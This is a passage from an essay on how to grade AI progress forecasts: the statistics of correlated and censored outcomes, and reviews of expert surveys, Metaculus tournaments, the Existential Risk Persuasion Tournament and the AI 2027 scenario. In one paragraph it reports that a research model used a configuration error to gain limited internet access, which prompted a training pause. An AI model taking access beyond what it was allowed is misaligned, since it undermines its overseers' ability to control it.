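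Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between any two of their results. With ten questions per group and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 47 forecasts needed to detect a 70 percent share therefore become 174, in about 18 separate groups. (For a sign test, ρ is the correlation between being late on one question and being late on another. A value of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between normally distributed errors.)

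Adding questions to the same group soon adds little information. A group of m questions is worth m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, ten questions about one trend are worth 2.7 independent questions, and a thousand are worth 3.3.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and outcomes from one period of AI progress aren't enough to improve it. If every event in that period is late, the cause may be an unexpected slowdown that affected them all or a lasting bias in the forecasts. Telling these causes apart requires forecasts from several periods, or about technologies that don't depend on the same trend. However, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* finds only a limited public record of scored forecasts that look more than about a year ahead.

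Correlation between questions can change a test's conclusion. If the questions in Dillon's data were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have had only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing 11 or fewer events. Dillon cautions that the true probability is higher because progress on different AI questions is correlated. With a design effect of 3.7, it would be roughly 14 percent.

### Events that have not happened yet

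Long-range forecasts are also hard to test because the events that happen early are the first to be graded. Suppose 100 perfectly calibrated forecasters each predict a different event, with a median wait of ten years and σ = 1. After three years, about 11 of the events have happened. All 11 came before the forecast median, so a grader who looks only at resolved questions will conclude that the forecasters predicted dates that were much too late.

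A list of broken deadlines makes forecasts look more optimistic than they were. If 100 calibrated forecasters each give a median wait of two years for a different event, about 50 of the events will not have happened after two years. A critic who lists only the missed deadlines will find about 50 failures and no successes, even though the forecasts were sound.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the first effect by simulating a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecaster's probabilities appeared too low whenever grading took place before all the deadlines had passed. The effect also appears in real data from Metaculus. Only 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had deadlines after Lehmann collected the data, but including them raised the frequency of events for given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.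 One of the 35 asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, and it could enter the data before its deadline only by resolving "yes".

For yes-or-no questions, Lehmann's remedy is to keep only those whose deadlines have passed, including the ones that resolved early. This discards a lot of information about long-range forecasts. He thinks it is better to collect the forecaster's probability for each period, because a grader can then work out the probability that the event happens by any given date.

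With a full distribution, a grader can use every forecast. The grader records F(arrival date) if the event has happened. Otherwise, the grader records F(today) and marks it as censored, meaning that the final percentile is known only to be higher. Kaplan and Meier's method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, combines the two kinds of record. In an invented example with ten forecasts, five events have happened, at percentiles 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.70, and the other five are censored at 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80.

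| Percentile at arrival | Forecasts still under observation | Estimated share not yet arrived | Estimated share arrived | Share expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 0.79 × 5/6 = 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 0.66 × 3/4 = 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 0.49 × 1/2 = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

At percentile 0.15, for example, eight forecasts remain under observation because one event has already arrived and one forecast was censored at 0.10. One of the eight events then arrives, so the share of events that have not arrived falls by an eighth.

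For calibrated forecasts, the estimated share of events that have arrived by each percentile should equal that percentile. If the share stays well below the percentile, the forecast dates were too early, and if it stays well above, they were too late. Here the two stay close. The average percentile of the five resolved events alone is 0.35, which would have suggested that the dates were too late.

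The grader can also calculate how many events should have happened by now. Each forecast, censored or not, contributes −ln(1 − u), where u is its recorded percentile. The ten contributions add up to 5.9 expected events. Five were observed, and chance could easily explain the difference. With larger samples, this comparison is a formal test called the one-sample log-rank test.

Haider and colleagues handle censored cases differently, by spreading each one evenly over the percentiles still possible. A case censored at 0.75 adds 20 percent of its weight to the group from 0.7 to 0.8 and 40 percent to each of the two groups above it. They point out that cases censored near zero add almost equal weight to every group, so a large number of them will make any set of forecasts look calibrated. Most forecasts about distant AI milestones are censored near zero. A Kaplan–Meier curve is safer, because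 the number of cases still under observation shows how little evidence there is at the higher percentiles.

Dillon's date questions show how much the unresolved cases matter. Of 41 questions about when something would happen in AI, 7 had resolved, 6 of them earlier than predicted. Dillon then checked what chance each of the 41 had been given of resolving by that time. Five had been given at least a 75 percent chance, but only two of those had resolved. He published only broad probability ranges, which imply that between 6 and 16 of the 41 should have resolved by then. The actual number, 7, is near the bottom of that range. Counting the unresolved questions therefore removes the apparent evidence that the predicted dates were too late, but it doesn't show that they were too early.

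When the grader has to reconstruct a forecast's curve, the percentiles also depend on which curve the grader chooses. If no automated coder exists at the start of 2027, Halstead's forecast from August 2026 will be censored at 0.12 on the lognormal curve derived earlier and at 0.21 on the Weibull. Publishing a forecast's full distribution avoids this ambiguity.

### Forecasts that affect the outcome

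A company can act to meet its own published date, but a warning may delay the event it predicts. If a forecast of an early date for a dangerous capability leads a government to restrict training, the capability will arrive later, and the forecast will seem optimistic about pace. A forecaster who gives an unconditional date should allow for such responses. One who doesn't want to predict them can make the forecast conditional on their absence, but then has to say what happens if the condition fails.

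Within weeks of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, which assume no slowdown, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), and OpenAI counted the pause as 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Read literally, the no-slowdown condition is already false, but an 11-day pause hardly matters to a forecast with a range of many years. A rule that cancelled the forecast for so short a pause would make it untestable. A better rule would cancel it only if slowdowns exceeded a limit set in advance, such as three months in total.

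Authors should not decide after the event whether a forecast's condition held. If they count early arrivals as successes but exclude late ones by blaming a pause, the remaining sample will make their dates look too late. Suppose 20 events split evenly around their forecast medians, and the authors exclude four of the late ones. Then 10 of the remaining 16, or 62.5 percent, arrived early.

Even an impartial rule can have this effect, because the longer an event takes, the more time the condition has to fail. The grader can correct for that by treating the failure as censoring. If the condition fails when F is 0.25, the grader records 0.25 as a censored value and ignores what happens later.

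This works only if the failure is unrelated to how close the event was. A pause prompted by a dangerous new capability would violate that assumption, because it would tend to come when progress was unusually fast. Censoring would then remove events that were about to happen early, making the remaining forecasts look more optimistic about pace than they were. The September pause followed a security failure by a research model, so a longer pause of the same kind might well cause this problem.

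### Vague questions and flawed benchmarks

A forecaster may judge the technology correctly and still get the formal question wrong. In Dillon's sample, one question required researchers to submit a result to a journal, and they met the technical requirements but didn't submit it. On other questions, performance didn't improve as expected, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it.

A question can remain unresolved after the event it asks about has happened. The person who wrote many of the AI questions on Metaculus told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he had not. If some of those events had already happened, a grader who entered them as censored at today's date would make the forecasts look too early.

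Faults in a benchmark can distort the result in either direction. If 8 of a test's 100 problems have wrong answer keys, a model that solves every problem correctly will score 92. A forecast of 95 would then fail, and the forecaster would appear optimistic about capability. But if the problems and answers leaked into the model's training data, it could score 95 before it had the skill the test was meant to measure. Forecasters should therefore name the benchmark version and state whether later corrections count. The grader can score the forecast on its exact wording and, separately, on the capability the forecaster had in mind, if the forecaster described it beforehand.

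### The minimum record

A forecast is testable if its author publishes five things before the outcome is known. The example is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date made | 1 March 2027 |
| Percentiles | P10 January 2028, P50 June 2029, P90 December 2036, with a 5% chance of "never" |
| Resolution rule | An independent evaluator reports at least 90% on version 2 of a named benchmark. The date of the report counts. If the evaluator withdraws the benchmark before then, the forecast is censored on that day |
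| Condition | No pauses in training at the leading company that add up to more than 90 days. If they do, the forecast is censored on the day they pass 90 |
| Full list | Number 7 of the 24 forecasts that the author made that day, all published together |

The example includes a 5 percent chance of "never", so an event that still has not happened after many decades would be censored at no more than 0.95.

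The full list establishes how many forecasts to count. If a forecaster publishes 24 forecasts and later mentions only the 5 that came true, or a critic mentions only the 5 that failed, a reader can look up the other 19. The list also shows which forecasts rest on the same assumption, so a grader can group them before counting.

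## Surveys and tournaments with known outcomes

Few AI forecasts have come with all five of these items, but several groups have answered fixed lists of questions about AI. Enough of the forecast dates have passed for others to grade the answers. The oldest list is from 2016, and the newest has questions about 2026. Graders have found errors in both directions, and the direction depends largely on what people were forecasting.

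### The 2016 expert survey

In 2016 Katja Grace, who later led the 2023 survey described above, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a bestseller. In one version of the questions, the researchers gave the number of years until each task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers to this version six and a half years later. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to, so he graded the forecasts for the first 5.5 years. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible within that period, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 15.

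To score the answers, he needed each task's probability at 5.5 years, which the researchers had not given, so he rounded down to the last stated probability. For 13 of the tasks, the median answers were a 10 percent chance within 5 years and a 50 percent chance within 10, and he treated all of these as 10 percent. A lognormal curve through those two points gives 13 percent at 5.5 years. Four other tasks had not reached 10 percent by then, and he rounded those up. The table shows the results when such curves replace the rounded figures for every task.

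| Probability at 5.5 years | Tasks expected | Tasks achieved | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 10, 50 or 90% | 6.8 | 10 | 0.21 |
| Read from lognormal curves | 9.2 | 10 | 0.22 |

The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it affects the apparent bias. Someone who added up the rounded probabilities would conclude that AI had beaten the experts' expectations by three tasks. Using the curves instead, the gap is less than one task, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two even if the tasks were independent. Levermore avoided this mistake by estimating the total separately, by eye, at about nine.

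He also checked whether the experts would have scored better with different dates. He reports that multiplying every wait by 1.5 would have worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both), and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. This suggests no large bias either way. But applying his stated rounding to his published table gives only 0.24 and 0.25, so the evidence against a bias of that size is weaker than he thought.

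### What a Brier score of 0.21 is worth

Readers of the analysis disagreed about how good 0.21 was. One argued that the experts did only slightly better than chance because random guessing scores 0.25, but accepted the correction that 0.25 is the score for answering 50 percent every time. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average when choosing 0 or 100 percent by coin toss, 0.33 when choosing any probability at random, and 0.36 when choosing at random among 10, 50 and 90 percent, the only values in the rounded forecasts.

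All of these baselines are easy to beat when most of the events don't happen. Someone who knew that about 9.2 of the 32 tasks would become feasible, but not which ones, and gave each a 29 percent chance would also have scored 0.22. The experts were therefore about right on how many tasks would become feasible, but their opinions about individual tasks barely improved their score.

The experts did have some sense of which tasks were easier. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, though that shuffle was unlucky and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. But the experts were too confident in their sense of which tasks were easier. They gave a 90 percent chance that a machine would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within six years, but none did.

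The verdicts on individual tasks are also debatable. Changing the verdicts on two tasks, beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft and explaining a program's moves, raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. One commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey* counted the second task as achieved, partly because ChatGPT had explained its own chess moves to him until it began making impossible ones.

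### A second grading, and the 2022 repeat

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same survey by comparing the year each task became possible with the median forecast. He counted six tasks that came earlier than forecast and six that came later, and found no consistent bias.

The two groups of six are not comparable because of the problem with unresolved events described above. All six early tasks had a median date of 2026, which was still in the future when he graded them. Nine other tasks with the same median date had not been achieved but could not yet be counted as late. A fairer comparison uses only the 11 tasks with medians up to 2023. By his dates, none of these were achieved early, two were achieved in the forecast year, and nine were achieved later or had not been achieved. Three of the nine were late by a year or less.

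The experts' nearest dates were therefore mostly too early. Their ten-year dates may have been too late, since six of the 15 tasks with a 2026 median had been achieved by early 2023, compared with about three implied by the experts' answers. (Two of the six are doubtful, because Alexander treats them as not achieved in later tables of the same article.) These opposite errors partly cancelled out, which helps explain why the total was nearly right. By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 median dates will have passed, so grading the forecasts again then will be much more informative.

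In the summer of 2022, Grace put the same questions to a new sample of 740 researchers. By the time Alexander graded this survey, nine tasks had been achieved, eight of them before the date by which the experts had given them only a 10 percent chance. If all 32 forecasts were calibrated, only about three tasks should ever be achieved that early. All nine also came before their median forecasts, but that alone is not evidence of miscalibration, because every median was in 2024 or later and no task could yet have been late.

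The eight are not separate surprises, because five of them came with a single product, ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed. The researchers' median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years. Of the nine achieved tasks, at least three others, including winning at poker, had already been achieved when the researchers answered, so their forecasts for those tasks reflect ignorance of recent results more than pessimism about future ones.

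Alexander suggests that experts who have never thought hard about a task choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. If someone says "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the task is achieved in 2023, the first forecast will look accurate and the second will be about five years too late. The data partly support him. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if the experts had always predicted the same wait, and not at all if they had been predicting fixed dates and learned nothing new.

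### Metaculus and the compute questions

Metaculus scores its forecasters' predictions, so they have more reason than survey respondents to think about each question. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a prize tournament on the site with 111 questions about AI progress. Forecast horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, and 69 questions had been resolved by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) calculated the outcome percentile for each resolved question, using the site's combined forecast when the question closed. It reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant more progress than forecasters had expected.

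| Category | Outcomes compared with forecasts | Forecasts were |
|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | more progress | too low |
| Computing hardware | less progress | too high |
| Number of research papers | fewer papers | too high |
| Economic indicators | slightly less growth, within chance | slightly too high |

When the analyst pooled all the questions, the percentiles were spread about evenly, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected no bias. With 69 questions, that test detects a problem only if the cumulative share of outcomes differs from the expected share by more than about 16 percentage points at some percentile. Forecasts that are too low for one quantity and too high for another can easily pass it. The gap between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, although the evidence was weaker for economics.

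The hardware questions were about supercomputers and the price of computing, though they are easy to misread as forecasts of the compute used to train AI. The supercomputer questions covered the world's 500 fastest machines, which mostly run scientific simulations, and several of the fastest had no graphics processors (GPUs). The price questions were about how much computing power a dollar would buy. The analyst later attributed the largest of these errors to a jump in GPU prices caused by pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The forecasters were too optimistic about the price of computing, but mainly because of one temporary shock that affected several questions.

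Forecasts that predicted too much progress tended to be badly wrong. In those cases, the outcome was more likely to fall below the forecaster's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, although a calibrated forecaster would see four times as many outcomes in the second range as in the first. The forecasts also had an average log score of 0.70 bits, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. This means they gave a typical outcome about 1.6 times the probability density that a forecast made in complete ignorance would have given it, compared with 4.5 times for the site as a whole.

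Dillon's earlier study of resolved Metaculus questions, discussed above for its yes-or-no and date questions, also covered 16 numeric questions about AI. Eight turned out faster or less safe than predicted, and eight slower or safer, so there was no sign of bias. The main fault was overconfidence, since only 2 of the 16 outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where 8 should have been. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about once in 500 attempts.

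Metaculus staff published their own, larger analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numeric ones. Lower scores are better.

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numeric questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of users' forecasts | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Forecast weighted by past accuracy | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Complete ignorance | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average of the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "at most 10" and "at most 11". A critic had called the site's forecasts on yes-or-no questions close to chance. In response, the staff calculated that even perfectly calibrated forecasters would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were uncertain. This is a good reply to the critic, but Dillon's sample showed that a respectable Brier score doesn't rule out bias.

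### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests between 2021 and 2023 in which people forecast scores on benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that scores on benchmarks such as MATH landed far into the upper tail of the forecast distributions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters were too low again in the contest for 2023, even though they knew about the earlier surprises.

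These two reviews disagree about who made the larger errors. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while the forecasts of superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments) were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that experts underestimated progress even more than the other forecasters.

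The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was larger and compared the two groups more directly. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes.

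The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. The measures include MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
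| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. How badly this reflects on them depends on how closely the four outcomes are related. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If all four depended entirely on one underlying trend, the chances could be as high as 2.3 and 8.6 percent, the probabilities the two groups gave to the outcome each thought least likely. Better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so the right figures are probably much closer to the second pair.

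The tournament also included questions about climate technology, and there the errors went the other way.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 1.7 times as much as superforecasters expected and 2.1 times as much as experts expected. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' forecast was too high by a factor of 32 and the experts' by a factor of 60. The superforecasters therefore can't simply have been pessimistic about technology in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

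One possible explanation for both results is that people use the same intuitive sense of pace for software and physical infrastructure. A laboratory can release a better model to millions of users within months, while a carbon capture plant needs a site, finance and years of construction. But two climate quantities and four related AI measures are far too few to test this explanation.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that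 change slowly. The comparison covers all the topics in the tournament, so it doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

Participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions did not hold consistently different views about long-term risks, so these results don't help readers choose whom to trust about the distant future.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

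At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 did. They were not typical of AI researchers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. This group therefore seemed more likely than most to be too optimistic about the pace of AI.

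Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results. The last column below shows the actual gain in each score divided by the gain the median participant expected. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced in December 2024 while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
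| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI describes the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but it wrote this when it had the outcome as 66.3 percent, which it later corrected to 72.6. On Cybench, some participants had expected AI companies to avoid publicising high scores that might alarm regulators, and others had not extended the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected companies to train their models specifically for the test. Faulty problems in the benchmark may partly explain why that forecast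 was too high.

The FrontierMath forecast was also less impressive than it looks. The median of forecasts made before the announcement of o3, which raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent, was about 30 percent below the eventual outcome. The median of forecasts made afterward was about 10 percent above it. The overall median was so accurate because it combined the two groups.

The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey's organisers had given participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI has since put the total at the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion.

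The total error, a factor of 1.9, has two parts. The median participant expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the starting figure, but it grew to 4.8 times the corrected one, so the growth forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4. The outdated starting figure on the form contributed another factor of almost 1.4. On this calculation, about half of the miss came from that figure, although Epoch AI considers the growth error more important.

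Participants overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. They underestimated how risky OpenAI would rate its own models. They gave a 60 percent chance that the company would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI assigned these ratings itself, so they also reflect how cautious the company chose to be.

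Between a third and two-fifths of the participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

Across all seven questions, the share was about 77 percent, close to the intended 80 and much better than Jørgensen's software professionals managed. But the figure reflects only seven outcomes, however many people made forecasts, and those who volunteered a range may have been more careful than those who didn't.

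Individual participants could differ from the group. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, scored her own answers in Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before the o3 announcement. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low, as was the group's. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference was well within chance.

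### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra published new forecasts for the end of 2026, with percentiles for several of them. One concerns the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR measures on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The last row gives the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

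| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Latest value when she forecast | P20 | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon at 50% success | 4.8 hours | 15 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours |
| Annualised revenue of the three companies | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Public concern | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

She seems to have learned from her revenue error. Her revenue forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 1.8, and her new P80 is 2.7 times her median, so an equally large surprise would fall inside her range. Her time horizon forecast may be hard to grade at the upper end. She notes that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and her 40-hour figure is a guess at the true value, which METR might not be able to establish.

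The Forecasting Research Institute is following a much larger group, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. The institute plans to run the panel for three years, so it should eventually provide repeated forecasts by the same people on questions with fixed rules, which most of the older studies lack. The institute has already corrected its reporting once, after commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that it had misdescribed a question in which participants predicted how the panel itself would judge events.

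Two of the panel's questions about 2026 already have partial answers. One is about the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert forecast 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The 2026 question can no longer resolve below that score, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

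The forecast was certainly too low, but the result is based on only 15 problems, as a reader of the post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. The forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems. A model that solves 5 of 15 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 15 to 58 percent on problems of this kind, so the score alone doesn't establish that AI reached the level forecast for 2030 four or five years early.

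Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts, superforecasters and the public forecast the longest time horizon at 80 percent success that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon METR had reported when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts' median, with more than seven months left in the year.

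Early results like these will tend to make the panel look too pessimistic about capability. A record can only rise, so it may pass either forecast during the year, but we can't know that either forecast was too high until the year ends. Grading only resolved questions creates a similar bias, making forecast dates look too late.

### Direction of error by quantity and year

The table covers each set of forecasts once, and the last column always compares the forecast with the outcome.

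| Forecasters | Quantity | Year of outcome | Forecasts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2016 | Number of tasks machines can do | 2023 | about right in total |
| Metaculus users, to 2021 | Number of AI events by a deadline | to 2021 | too high |
| Metaculus tournament | Benchmark scores | to 2023 | too low |
| Metaculus tournament | Computing hardware | to 2023 | too high |
| Metaculus tournament | Research papers | to 2023 | too high |
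| Metaculus tournament | Economic indicators | to 2023 | slightly too high, within chance |
| Steinhardt's contests, 2021–2022 | Benchmark scores | 2022–2023 | too low |
| Experts, 2022 | Dates of AI tasks | to 2023 | too late |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Four measures of AI progress | to 2025 | too low or too late |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Cost of hydrogen | 2024 | too low |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Carbon captured from the air | 2024 | too high |
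| AI Digest readers, 2024–2025 | Five benchmark scores | 2025 | two close, two too low, one too high |
| AI Digest readers, 2024–2025 | AI companies' revenue | 2025 | too low |
| AI Digest readers, 2024–2025 | Public concern | 2025 | too high |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Programming score | 2026 | too low |

These 15 rows contain far fewer than 15 independent observations. Four of them, from the Metaculus tournament's benchmarks to the persuasion tournament's AI measures, largely reflect the same unexpected improvement in language models between 2021 and 2025. The first two rows also overlap in time and subject. If each group of rows about similar quantities in overlapping years counts as one observation, the table has about nine independent observations about AI and two about climate technology.

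Only four of the nine are about capability. Forecasts were roughly right or slightly too high for the years up to 2023, clearly too low for 2021 to 2025, mixed for 2025 alone, and too low on the one settled question for 2026. Even four is a generous count, because the grading of the 2016 survey includes tasks that ChatGPT was the first to achieve. Even if all four had erred in the same direction, a sign test would have given a 12.5 percent probability of a result this one-sided by chance.

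## How the AI 2027 scenario compares with events

The *AI 2027* scenario is a single story, whereas surveys and tournaments collect many people's answers to separate questions. The story leads to superintelligence around the end of 2027 and includes dated figures for test scores, company revenue, computing power and the speed of research. Its authors graded it in February and August 2026 and compared one part of it with new evidence in November.

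### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A value of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

A simple way to calculate the multiplier for a test score is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, the scenario started from 72 percent and predicted 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The predicted gain was 13 points and the actual gain was 2.5, so the multiplier is 2.5/13, or 0.19.

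The result depends on the grading date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score for 2025 as 80.9 percent. If the scenario predicted a 13-point gain in four months, and the actual gain was 8.9 points in nine months, the multiplier rises to 0.30.

A reader pointed out on the AI Futures Project's blog that OpenAI no longer considers this benchmark a good measure of frontier coding, because some of its tests are faulty and models have seen some of the solutions in training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so the multiplier of 0.19 is weak evidence of how fast coding ability grew.

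For a date, the multiplier compares waiting times. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, a valuation of $500 billion comes in June, two months later, but OpenAI reached it in October, six months later. That gives a multiplier of about one third. (A private company's valuation usually changes only when investors buy shares, so the true delay may have been shorter.)

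The same calculation converts a pace multiplier into a forecast date. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, starting 21 months after publication. If events move at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff begins in December 2027.

### The February grading

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 quantitative predictions from AI 2027 and concluded that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across them, which gives between 58 and 66 percent depending on the type of average. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

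The difference comes from computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. It had grown mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. If the seven compute predictions had an average multiplier of 0.95 (an invented figure), the other eight would have to average 0.575 to produce the overall mean of 0.75. If compute were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four also averaged 0.575, the mean would be (0.95 + 4 × 0.575)/5, or 0.65, because compute's weight would fall from 47 percent to 20 percent.

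The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because its main uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of compute will make AI, and it can measure capability directly. That is a good reason for predicting coding automation, but there is less reason to discount compute when judging the authors' general forecasting skill. Still, seven predictions about related quantities provide less evidence than seven independent ones, so 47 percent of the weight is too much even for that purpose.

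At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved its projection to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both projections are sensitive to when AI begins to speed up its own development. A constant multiplier stretches every part of the scenario equally, but a delay in that speedup would slow the later parts more than the earlier ones.
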